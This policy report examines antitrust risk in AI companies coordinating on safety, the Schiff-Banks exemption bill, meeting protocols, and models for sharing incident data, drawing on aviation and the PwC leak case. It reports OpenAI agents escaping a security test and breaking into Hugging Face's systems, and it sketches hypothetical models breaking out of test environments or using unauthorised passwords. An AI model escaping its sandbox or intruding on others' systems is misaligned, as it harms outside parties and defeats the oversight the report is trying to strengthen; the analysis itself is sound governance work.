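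Cartel cases usually depend on leaked emails or an informer. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that this complaint has neither and relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, adds two allegations of private contact: a working group of company representatives that has met since July, and several weeks of work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI confirmed.

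*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because it shows rivals can agree by accepting an open invitation. But the film distributors in that case had changed their terms, and it is less clear that calling an essay right commits a company to anything. The alleged harm is also unusual because subscription prices did not rise. Instead, the plaintiffs say customers will get less improvement for the same money. If slower progress made a $20 subscription worth $18, each subscriber would lose $2 a month. According to Levine, the plaintiffs concede in the complaint that the effect has not yet shown up in products.

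The suit does not challenge safety measures in themselves. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding alone to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. That concession follows the line the Supreme Court drew in *Noerr*, and it leaves room for an advisory body. The plaintiffs would have had little to object to if A to E had each advised a regulator to slow everyone down.

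Using the waiver request against Anthropic is a less attractive part of the case, because other companies will stop asking the government for permission if doing so becomes evidence of guilt.

The defendants had until mid-October to answer the complaint, and the first case conference is due on 23 December 2026. There is no public sign that the court has ruled on the claim, and it has not yet certified the case as a class action.

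### The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

A bill already before Congress, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would give the companies some of what Amodei asked for. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and two representatives introduced it in the House. There is no public sign that either chamber has passed it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

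The text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, starts by defining six risks that companies could work on together:

1. A hostile country (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
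3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes people to lose control of it, with serious consequences.
4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

The list leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. Developers who wanted to cooperate on those could rely only on ordinary law.

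Section 3 then protects two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or help each other with a covered risk, in good faith and without telling anyone first. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce a covered risk, but only after notifying the head of the Justice Department's competition division in writing. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the planned restriction, so a general wish to slow frontier AI development would probably not be enough.

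The companies would have to give notice by letter but would not need approval. The bill sets no waiting period, so five developers could send the letter on Monday and stop work on Tuesday. It also sets no maximum length for a delay. The letter would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the Justice Department could use it only to decide whether to go to court. The developers' customers might never learn why every large company had postponed its models.

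Several other clauses are there to prevent abuse:

- Exclusive purpose. No more than an insubstantial part of the cooperation may serve another aim. If A and B discuss a dangerous flaw and then how the repair will affect their launch dates, they could lose their protection.
- Internal controls. A company that receives information has to use it for security and take reasonable steps to limit other uses. In practice, B's safety engineers would have to keep what they learn about A from B's sales team.
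- Burden of proof. The exemption is a defence that companies have to prove, by showing that good faith and the exclusive purpose are more likely than not. They could therefore still face a lawsuit, with all its costs, before a court accepted the defence.
- Injunctions. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their defence. Even if they succeeded, the attorney general could still stop it by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall.

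The bill's protection for sharing information also does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Senator Schiff's office says these remain illegal in general, but the bill's list applies only to information-sharing, not to joint delays. Companies that used a delay to hide price-fixing would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. A boycott is harder to rule out, because refusing to supply certain customers is one way of limiting release. The office's summary also mentions advance notice "before any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

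### How it differs from the 2015 cybersecurity law

The bill's sponsors had a model in cybersecurity law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to warn competitors about hackers because their lawyers had told them that sharing information was risky. The agencies issued a statement that competition law should not get in the way of legitimate sharing. The statement did not remove all doubt, and about 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

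| | 2015 cybersecurity law | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Information companies may share | Signs of cyber threats, and ways to defend against them | Anything related to the six AI risks |
| Joint delays of products | Not covered | Covered, after written notice |
| Topics that stay off limits | Price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, price and cost information, customer lists and future competitive plans | The same, without customer lists and future competitive plans, and only for information-sharing |
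| Expiry date | Yes. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 | None |

The third row omits the ban on discussing future plans. The sponsors could hardly keep that ban for joint delays, because companies cannot coordinate a delay without discussing their plans. But they also dropped it for ordinary information-sharing, which seldom requires a company to reveal when it will launch, so restoring it there would have little downside.

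The information being shared also differs. A sign of a cyber threat is typically a malicious address or a piece of harmful code, and sharing it tells a rival almost nothing about the sharing firm's products. A dangerous test result from an unreleased model reveals that the model exists and roughly how capable it is. The 2015 law is therefore a weaker precedent for sharing test results than for sharing the accounts behind a distillation attempt.

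### Exemption, guidance or neither

Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the text and supports the bill, argue for it in Just Security. They say the existing ways to get legal assurance are too slow or too narrow. An FTC opinion or a Justice Department review can take months. A 1984 law that reduces the risk for registered joint research generally requires formal arrangements and, according to Felstead, excludes agreements that restrict output. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members. New guidance from the agencies would be welcome but would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

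The later *Buist* suit supports that last point, because private subscribers brought it without waiting for any agency to act. The Law Reform Institute's members also give a good example of a useful joint delay. If several companies wanted to give the government more than thirty days to examine a new model, each might worry about falling behind, and an agreement would remove that worry. The bill's supporters include Google and the Software and Information Industry Association.

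The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked experts whether competing AI companies need special protection from antitrust law to coordinate on safety, and published their anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common view was that companies need guidance from the antitrust agencies, including prompt replies to those that submit a plan, but not an exemption. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought Congress would probably write a rule that technology soon made obsolete, whereas the agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one was open to an exemption, and another said it would be better for the government to regulate AI directly.

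Since 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has given companies informal advice on planned environmental agreements, and it does not expect to fine those that follow the advice in good faith. An AI regulator could ask its competition authority to offer the same service. Customers could still sue, but few would want to challenge a plan that the authority had examined.

Other critics do not trust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. The subscribers' lead lawyer also objects to leaving safety to what he calls "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Competition forces each frontier developer to spend heavily on the next model or lose customers. If they all delay their next models by six months, they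 postpone that spending while subscribers keep paying for the old ones. A cartel and a careful industry would want the same delay, so the delay alone does not show whether the motive is profit or safety.

Cooperation that sounds responsible has led to an antitrust case before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back devices that reduce smog. They had agreed to develop the devices jointly and share the patents. According to the government, the effect was that no company would gain by being first. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

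The supporters make a good case for sharing facts about attacks and dangerous flaws, and the harm to customers would be small if the ban on discussing future plans were restored. The critics have the better argument on joint delays, because a secret letter that nobody has to approve is too little control over an agreement between the largest companies to stop competing on their main product. A better version would require the Justice Department's approval within a few days, an expiry date for each delay, and public notice that a delay exists, without the dangerous details. Felstead would prefer that Congress order developers to stop at defined thresholds, so that they would have nothing to agree on.

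No American exemption would bind the European Commission either. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 101.

### A protocol for the council's meetings

An advisory body does not have to wait for Congress to act before it meets. Competitors can lawfully discuss almost everything a regulator needs to ask them, as long as somebody keeps the conversation to those topics. The safest approach is a standard protocol that every member signs before the first meeting.

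Officials write the agenda and send it out a week ahead with all the papers, and a competition lawyer checks both. The chair does not accept new items on the day or allow an "any other business" slot. If an emergency forces a late item, the lawyer clears it first.

**Topics.** Delegates are less likely to fall silent out of excessive caution if they know what they can talk about as well as what they cannot. For the sixty-day rule, the list might look like this:

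| Members may discuss | Members may not discuss |
|---|---|
| Which tests find which kinds of flaw, and how long each takes | When a company will finish testing or launch an unreleased model |
| Whether the draft rule is clear and practical | What companies will do voluntarily until the rule applies |
| A flaw that affects several models, and how to repair it | Whether to refuse or restrict the same customers or suppliers |
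| A combined estimate of costs that officials have prepared | Any company's own costs, prices, computing budget or hiring plans |

Companies send their individual figures to the regulator separately. The rules on sharing data should specify how many companies an estimate must combine before it is safe to show to rivals.

Developers should send engineers or safety staff who have no part in setting prices or choosing launch dates. These delegates cannot reveal a launch date they do not know, and they have less use for a rival's date if they learn it.

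A lawyer who works for the regulator or the competition authority should attend every session with more than one developer present, including subgroups and calls, and should be able to stop a discussion without the chair's agreement. The companies' own lawyers are a poor substitute because each protects one client and none has a duty to protect customers or F. The EU's Signatory Taskforce needs the same arrangement when rivals discuss how to interpret a clause about each other's risky releases.

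**Minutes.** An official records who attended, what they discussed and when anyone arrived or left. Companies' lawyers often prefer minutes with little detail, because plaintiffs can demand them in a lawsuit. But detailed minutes are the best protection for a delegate who behaved properly. If the records of the Bank of England subgroup had set out how the dealers shared orders, someone senior might have become concerned much sooner.

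Between meetings, the regulator provides a single channel for members' messages and keeps a copy of everything in it. Members do not set up their own chat group. The protocol also covers dinners and journeys.

The protocol will not stop every careless remark. During a debate on the draft rule, C's delegate might say, "Sixty days won't hurt us, we're not shipping before March." The others should then do the following:

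1. Someone objects at once, aloud. Any member can do this, and the protocol should make it a duty for all of them, because in European law silence can look like consent.
2. The chair stops the discussion, and the lawyer decides whether it can continue. The minutes record the objection and the subject, but not the date itself, or they would spread the information further.
3. If the talk goes on, members leave and ask the official to note the time. Staying quietly until the end of the meeting is what gets companies into trouble.
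4. The same day, each delegate tells their own company's lawyer what they heard and nobody else. The lawyer keeps the information away from the people who decide on prices and launches, and writes to the regulator to say that the company did not want it and will not use it.
5. The chair reports the incident within one working day to a named senior official outside the council's staff. That official decides whether to tell the competition authority. The Bank's chief dealer had doubts about what he heard and kept them to himself, so the decision to report should not depend on how serious the chair thinks the matter is.

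If the remark was part of a real arrangement, a company has a strong reason to report it to the competition authority before the others do. In the United States and the EU, the first cartel member to confess can escape punishment by the authorities, as Daimler did.

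## Sharing safety information without exposing trade secrets

The meeting protocol keeps launch dates and prices out of the council's discussions. But the regulator still has to collect facts about unreleased models, and developers have good reason to warn each other about dangerous faults. Many of these facts are competitively sensitive. Dividing the information up helps, because most reports contain some parts that every developer could safely read and others that only officials should see.

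### Six kinds of safety information

| Kind | Who needs it | How fast | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | The victim, the regulator and developers with a similar set-up | Hours if it is still going on, otherwise days | How well the company supervises its models, and sometimes what it is testing |
| Vulnerability | Whoever can repair it, then developers whose models may share it | Hours or days, and before any attacker hears | Which defences are weak, but little about the company's plans |
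| Test method | Testers, developers and critics | Weeks or months | What the company worries about |
| Dangerous-capability result | The regulator, and officials who handle that danger | Before anyone outside the company can use the model | That a new model exists, how strong it is and that it may be late |
| Safeguard that works | Every developer, including F | Days if it stops a current attack, otherwise weeks | What the protection costs, and how to copy it |
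| Release date | The regulator, if it has to schedule tests | When officials book the tests | The company's commercial plans |

One event can produce all six. Suppose A's unreleased model is practising on a simulated network, finds a gap in the test software and breaks into a real company's server. A closes the gap with a new filter and postpones the model's launch from May to July. The server's owner and the regulator need to hear about the break-in the same day. Other developers that use the same test software need to know about the gap and the filter within a day or two, but not that the model was A's. Only officials need the details of how well the model attacks, and only the regulator needs to know that the launch has moved to July.

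Legal reporting deadlines are mostly too long to warn other developers in time. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 generally allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers want time to find out what happened, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that short deadlines that assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. A regulator can avoid this by asking for a few lines about the fault immediately and a full account later.

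### Reporting to the regulator alone

Reporting only to the regulator reveals the least to rivals, so it suits release dates and dangerous test results, but the company has to trust officials to keep them secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and they can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

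The duty to delete limits what a hacker could steal, but it also makes it harder for officials to notice in 2029 that a new incident resembles one from 2026. They could keep a short description of each case without the company's name.

The main weakness of this channel is that other developers may never find out what was learned. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research institute GovAI, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

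Other companies learned about the OpenAI incident anyway, because it became public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They seem to have searched their own records because they had heard about the incident at OpenAI. If so, telling rivals about an incident can uncover others that the regulator would not have known to ask about.

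The regulator should therefore be required to turn reports into warnings. For example, an official could have two working days to write a version of company A's report that leaves out its name and plans. A would then have a day to object to particular phrases, and the official would decide whether to change them. Without the deadline, a company could delay a useful warning for weeks by arguing about its wording.

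### Anonymous alerts to everyone

Banks have a well-established way to send such warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a membership organisation in which financial firms tell each other about cyberattacks, fraud and physical threats. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* let members voluntarily submit what they have seen, such as an attempted break-in or an unpublished vulnerability. Software extracts the technical signs of the attack, and the centre checks them against other sources and sends an alert that names the member only with its consent.

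Each item has a colour that determines how far it can travel:

- Red information stays with the recipients the source has chosen.
- Amber information can go to colleagues who need it, and to service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality.
- Green information can go to peers and trusted government partners, but not through public channels.
- White information can go to anyone.

Unmarked information is treated as amber, so forgetting the label does not release a secret. Firms that leave the organisation must still respect red and amber labels.

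FS-ISAC also keeps regulators out of its members' channels, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information, for example to protect their own systems. It shares a member's information with government partners only with that member's explicit permission, and even then it does not name the member. Central banks and regulators have their own forum, where they can also submit information anonymously, according to FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules*. This separation lets a bank describe a break-in without giving its supervisor evidence to use against it, but it also means that supervisors may miss a pattern that every bank can see.

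Members may not discuss any firm's prices, sales or plans, and each member decides for itself how to respond to an alert. The rules do not include the number of alerts the centre sends, so they are better evidence of how to protect members than of how much members share.

An AI regulator could copy the colours and the anonymous alerts, but anonymity is much weaker among five companies than among thousands. Suppose an alert describes a fault in agents that can operate a computer, and only companies A, B and C sell them. If the fault is A's, B knows that the report came from A or C. The regulator can hide the source better by running the same test on every developer's models before it sends the alert. If several models fail, the regulator can truthfully say so in the alert, and A no longer stands out. During an attack there is no time for this, and officials should send the warning even if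 other developers may guess whose model it was.

### A small team of named people

Some safety information is too sensitive to send to everyone but too useful for officials to keep to themselves. For example, engineers from several companies may need to examine a working example of a safeguard together. The regulator can then choose a few people from each developer, have them sign confidentiality terms and keep them out of pricing and launch decisions. Lawyers use similar "clean teams" when competitors planning a merger need to compare data before they are allowed to combine.

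The closest AI precedent is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern", including abilities related to weapons, hacking and autonomous action. According to the Forum's brief, recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety or security purposes, such as improving defences, designing tests and training a model to close a known safety gap.

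The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, says that member companies exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. In May the Forum added that this had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no numbers for either claim, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies have shared.

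The agreement leaves gaps that a regulator would have to fill. Incidents are not one of its three categories, although a report about an escaped agent might qualify under autonomy. Sharing began with the six members, and in May the Forum still described its plans to bring in other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments as future work. F would learn about a jailbreak that works on its models only if someone outside the agreement told it.

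Limits on use are also hard to enforce. The *Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) of CI-ISAC, an Australian group that shares information about cyber threats, forbid members to take any competitive advantage from what they learn through the group. The rule is good, but B's engineer can't be made to forget that A's new model is strong at chemistry, so who is on the team matters more.

The way the NIST AI Consortium's contract keeps track of participants is worth copying. The contract names each participant and also covers people who help with the research but never meet anyone from NIST or another member. A new team member cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming that person. This is slow, but it gives NIST a complete list of people to ask if a secret leaks.

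American law on these research agreements bars a federal laboratory from disclosing trade secrets it receives from a partner, and lets the laboratory keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. These rules bind the government, but secrecy among the consortium's hundreds of members depends on the contract.

### Closed sessions

An advisory body may need to discuss confidential information before it can give advice. The FDA, whose drug committees often receive confidential company data, has detailed rules for closing meetings. According to the text on FindLaw, no committee meeting may be entirely closed. The commissioner must approve each closed portion in writing, with the chief counsel's agreement, and publish the reasons in the meeting notice. The closed portion must be as short as possible and, where feasible, come after the open one.

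The FDA may close an advisory committee session to protect trade secrets, but ordinarily not to discuss general test protocols for a class of drugs, information that is already public, or advice that does not itself need secrecy. If a company can summarise its data without revealing a secret, it must present the summary in the open portion, according to FindLaw's *Portions of advisory committee meetings*.

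The FDA's attendance rules protect a company's trade secrets from its competitors as well as from the public. When an advisory committee discusses trade secrets, those present can include the voting members, certain consumer representatives, consultants, FDA staff and the people presenting the data, but not the industry's non-voting representatives. If the official in charge and the chair let in anyone else, that portion of the meeting becomes open to every interested person, so they have a strong reason to turn away even a friendly outsider. Anyone who enters without their approval has to leave, and the session stays closed.

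The council could use the same arrangement to discuss A's test results. Everyone would first discuss in the open how the test works and whether sixty days is long enough to run it. The seven members with no tie to a developer would then hear A's engineers while the delegates of B, C, D and E waited outside. An AI regulator would also need to be able to close a session for security reasons, because the details of some tests could teach an attacker how to build a weapon or break into a system.

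Officials should still put A's technical claims to the other developers separately, without saying whose they are. The regulator should also keep a confidential transcript so that a later investigator can check what A told the members. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the FDA to record the closed portions of meetings and never discard the recordings.

### A neutral aggregator

Aviation has the best example of a neutral aggregator, a third party that collects data from competitors and passes on only combined or anonymised results. In 2007 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). The airlines would not share sensitive flight data until they had agreed on how to protect it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, became the trusted third party.

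MITRE receives data from aircraft recorders, voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, and radar records. It removes details that identify a flight, such as the tail number, before analysts combine the sources. FAA's *Report on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* (2020) states the main promises to participants: the programme will use the data only to find and reduce system-wide safety problems, and nobody will use it to punish them. A board of officials and industry representatives approves studies. Each airline can compare itself with an anonymous average of the others.

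In 2020, the programme had 45 commercial carriers, more than 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports, according to the FAA. It had fewer than a million flight records at the start. MITRE says 46 airlines, covering over 99% of American airline operations, now contribute data.

It has also changed how aircraft fly. ASIAS's *About*, the programme's own history, says that its analysis of terrain warnings led to three safety measures in 2009. In 2014 a joint government and industry team adopted the first measures based entirely on this kind of data, without waiting for an accident. In Denver, an analysis of collision risk led to a new approach path in 2022 that keeps aircraft approaching parallel runways further apart. Participants took time to trust the programme, and did not agree to combine their data flight by flight until 2015.

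Then, on 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates air accidents, found evidence of the danger in existing records. Radar-based data showed that between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. ASIAS had access to these data but did not actively monitor them.

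Several organisations that could have acted did not know enough. PSA Airlines, which flew the jet, took part in ASIAS but could not see the radar-based data, and the army did not take part. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one of them changed its procedures once it found out.

The NTSB blamed this failure on both limited access to the data and limited use of it. The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to many of the sources but missed the pattern because its reviewers looked at events one at a time and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. In February, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and to notify those involved while the records still exist.

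An AI aggregator would need the same two duties. Someone on its staff should be required to look for patterns across companies and report them, and the aggregator should be able to warn a company about that company's models. To give these warnings, it would have to replace each company's name with a code instead of deleting it. Thieves would want the key linking codes to names, so the aggregator should lock it away, separately from the data.

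The aggregator must also be independent of the companies whose data it holds. *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), an inspector general's audit, describes MITRE as protecting the data for the purposes the ASIAS board directs. If five developers sat on such a board, they could refuse to approve a study likely to embarrass them. The regulator should be able to order a study without their consent.

### What an average reveals about five companies

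Averaging hides an individual airline's figure because the average includes dozens of other airlines, but an average across five AI developers can reveal one developer's figure.

Published averages can reveal one company's incident count when a new company joins. Suppose an aggregator publishes only the average number of incidents per company each quarter. Companies A, B, C and D average 20, for a total of 80. E joins the next quarter and the average rises to 26, for a total of 130. If the first four had 80 again, anyone can subtract to find that E had 50. Even if each of the four had up to two incidents more or fewer than before, their total would be between 72 and 88, so E had between 42 and 58.

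The number might also be unfair to E, which may log every odd event while A logs only those that hurt someone. Aviation had the same problem. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by an NTSB investigator, notes that close encounters had no standard definition and that ASIAS's first estimates conflicted with later ones. Companies need a common definition of an incident before they compare counts.

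American companies used to have a rule of thumb for combining data safely. In the 1990s the Justice Department and the FTC wrote a "safety zone" for hospitals and doctors who compared prices and wages, and other industries borrowed it. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

1. A third party ran it.
2. The data were more than three months old.
3. At least five companies contributed to each statistic.
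4. No company supplied more than 25% of a statistic, by weight.
5. Nobody could identify a particular company's figures in the results.

Both agencies withdrew the policy in 2023. Justice Department officials argued that modern data tools had made the old conditions unsafe and that a third party could sometimes make an exchange more harmful. Meeting the old conditions no longer protects anyone, but they are still a useful minimum test. Both incident averages fail it. The first covers only four companies, and in the second, E supplied 50 of the 130 incidents, or 38%.

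Suppose a third party wants to publish the total amount the five developers spent on testing last year. A accounts for 40% of it, B for 25%, C for 20%, D for 10% and E for 5%. The survey has enough contributors, its data is old enough, and B's share is exactly at the 25% limit, but the survey fails because A's share exceeds that limit.

Leaving A out makes things worse, because the remaining four companies are one short of the minimum and B's share rises from 25% to 42% (25 out of 60). Adding companies works only if they are large. With A supplying 40 units, the total must reach 160 to bring A's share down to 25%. Newcomers would have to contribute 60 units, as much as B, C, D and E together, which no group of smaller developers is likely to do.

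With exactly five contributors the average share is 20%, so the rule allows the largest to be only a quarter bigger than average. About five leading companies will rarely be that equal. The regulator should therefore assume it cannot safely show the companies a combined figure for costs, computing or incidents, even through a neutral third party. If the council needs an estimate of what sixty days of testing costs, officials can build one from public prices for computing and staff.

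Describing findings in words is usually safer than publishing numbers, and more useful to engineers. For example, "Models escaped from tests because the test software was connected to the internet" helps every developer, and it does not identify any one company if officials have seen the problem at several. Where a count matters, the aggregator can say that at least three companies have seen a fault, without giving the total. It should not publish a new figure just because one company has joined or left.

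From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on serious AI incidents. So few large developers have to report that a careful reader may be able to match an anonymous case to a company, especially if newspapers have covered the incident.

A larger pool would help because each company's share of it would be smaller. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026), which could enlarge the pool if Chinese and European developers contributed as well as American ones. But the pilot would also have to work for governments that regard some of these facts as matters of national security.

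### Promises not to punish or publish

Companies report more if they expect no penalty or bad publicity, which is why the airlines demanded such a promise before they joined ASIAS. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that AI companies will limit what they share if joining a sharing group triggers a duty to report to the regulator. The Forum's members would benefit if regulators accepted this argument, but the reasoning is sound. GovAI, which has no such stake, also recommends piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

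A promise never to use a company's reports against it can protect negligence. Suppose company E reports in March that an agent escaped from a test because of a faulty setting, does not fix the setting, and reports a second escape in June. The regulator could not use either report against E, so E could keep reporting escapes without fixing the setting.

American aviation makes a more careful promise to individual pilots. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and a pilot who reports a mistake to it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The pilot loses this protection if the breach was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or came within five years of another violation. The FAA can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere.

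The promise also works better for pilots because the rest of aviation oversight is strict. Pilots need licences, airlines have inspectors, and some events require a report. AI developers face much less oversight of this kind. If the regulator gave them a general amnesty, it might have few other ways to find out what went wrong.

GovAI wants to make it compulsory to report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit them better, because too many minor reports can hide the serious ones. The events of summer 2026 support GovAI's position, since the companies already had a voluntary agreement and still had incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The Forum is right that "near miss" is too vague for a legal duty. The regulator could list a few types that developers must always report, such as a model leaving its test environment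 or using a password nobody gave it, and leave the rest voluntary.

For the voluntary reports, a promise not to punish should have limits:

- It covers the report, not the event. If a whistleblower or the regulator's own testers find the same facts, officials can use them.
- It does not cover deliberate breaches, concealment or harm to outsiders.
- It ends if the company fails to make the repair it has agreed to by the agreed date.

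Delayed publication is better than permanent secrecy. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. A regulator could delay disclosure of AI vulnerabilities in the same way, and publish a short account of each serious incident once the danger has passed. The account can leave out unreleased products, but it should name the company if the incident caused real harm.

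Any promise of secrecy also needs an exception for independent investigators. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the FAA's air traffic organisation declined to give the NTSB detailed data on near-collisions during the inquiry, saying the work would duplicate its own. The FAA's objection did not depend on any promise to airlines, but a broad promise would have given it a better excuse. Under FS-ISAC's rules, a court order can override confidentiality, but whoever receives one should warn FS-ISAC first, as far as the law allows.

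A formal promise is not enough if the people who notice a problem are afraid of their managers. Air traffic controllers at Reagan National filed 520 reports in a protected system between January 2011 and August 2023, and said they felt comfortable using it. Yet an NTSB investigator said managers in the wider organisation often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad, and that some staff would speak to the board only when they had retired or were about to. Pilots in the army brigade involved filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. AI engineers could be in the same position, so the regulator should let them report directly and protect them from dismissal, even when their employer chooses to stay silent.

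## Keeping the regulator's plans confidential

A regulator also has secrets that companies would like to know, such as where it will set a threshold, when a rule will take effect and which model it is about to restrict. To get useful advice, officials often have to reveal some of this to people who could profit from it. Tax and finance ministries have had this problem for much longer than AI regulators, and two of their leaks are documented almost email by email.

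### How PwC sold what Treasury told it

In 2013 Australia's Treasury was working on tax rules to stop multinational companies from shifting their profits abroad. It invited specialists from accounting firms, law firms and large companies to advise it in confidence. One of them was Peter Collins, a partner who led international tax at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Australia. In December 2013 he signed a personal promise not to disclose anything from the consultation without approval.

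PwC also earned fees from the kind of multinationals the rules targeted. According to PwC Australia's *Review of Tax Confidentiality Breaches and Related Questions* (2023), Collins forwarded the unsigned form to Tom Seymour, who ran the tax practice, but nobody appears to have noticed the conflict of interest. The firm kept no register of confidentiality promises, so its legal and risk staff did not know about this one.

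The plans reached PwC's clients in stages:

1. In April 2015 Collins emailed colleagues that the government was considering a tax on diverted profits like Britain's. Newspapers were reporting the same thing, but Collins had attended confidential meetings on the subject that month.
2. In early May another partner, Paul McNab, told potential clients that Collins was helping a small group in Treasury to design the options, and that confidentiality agreements prevented him from giving details.
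3. On 12 May the government published a draft law that would start on 1 January 2016. Some people expected a delay. On 5 August Collins told two internal mailing lists that the date would hold, and McNab told at least one client the same day that January remained likely.
4. PwC offered clients ways to restructure that met the law's requirements but kept their Australian tax low. In January 2016 McNab wrote to Seymour that the "accuracy of the intelligence" from Collins had helped the firm to win this work.

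The Australian Senate committee report *PwC* (2023) says that 63 people at the firm received at least one email with confidential information about the law. It adds that Collins's disclosures put A$180 million of tax a year at risk and that the project earned PwC at least A$2.5 million. The firm replies that its partners seem to have based the structures on the published draft, and quotes a senior tax official who said that Australia lost no money. The two companies that first adopted the most disputed structure later replaced it.

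If PwC is right, the most valuable information its clients got from the leak was the date the law would take effect. That was still an advantage, because a company that trusted the date could start restructuring while others waited to see whether Treasury would postpone the law.

### Eight years to come out

The tax office noticed in April 2016 that companies were working around the new law, and it demanded documents from the large accounting firms. PwC withheld many of them as legally privileged. The Senate committee thinks PwC did this to hide its plans, but PwC denies it. In late 2017 tax officials found hints that Collins had broken his promise. Secrecy rules prevented them from telling Treasury the details, so they could express only general concerns. In February 2018 Collins signed a new confidentiality agreement with Treasury, his third.

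The federal police looked at some documents in 2018, and after about a year they and the tax office concluded that there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. In 2020 the tax office took the matter to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax advisers. PwC had missed two chances to find the problem itself. In 2017 its staff asked Collins about one suspicious email, and he answered, apparently correctly, that he had not signed anything for that particular consultation. In 2019 they wrongly assumed that colleagues had already investigated thoroughly, and nobody searched for other agreements until March 2021.

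The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) cancelled Collins's registration and banned him from registering again for two years. It ordered PwC to train its staff, keep a register of conflicts and report on its progress twice a year. The penalties for the firm were mild, and Seymour, by then its chief executive, called the matter a "perception issue". In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's emails. Seymour stepped down within a week, and Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation. Soon afterwards PwC agreed to sell its government consulting business for one Australian dollar. Losing its government clients cost the firm far more than the Board's orders.

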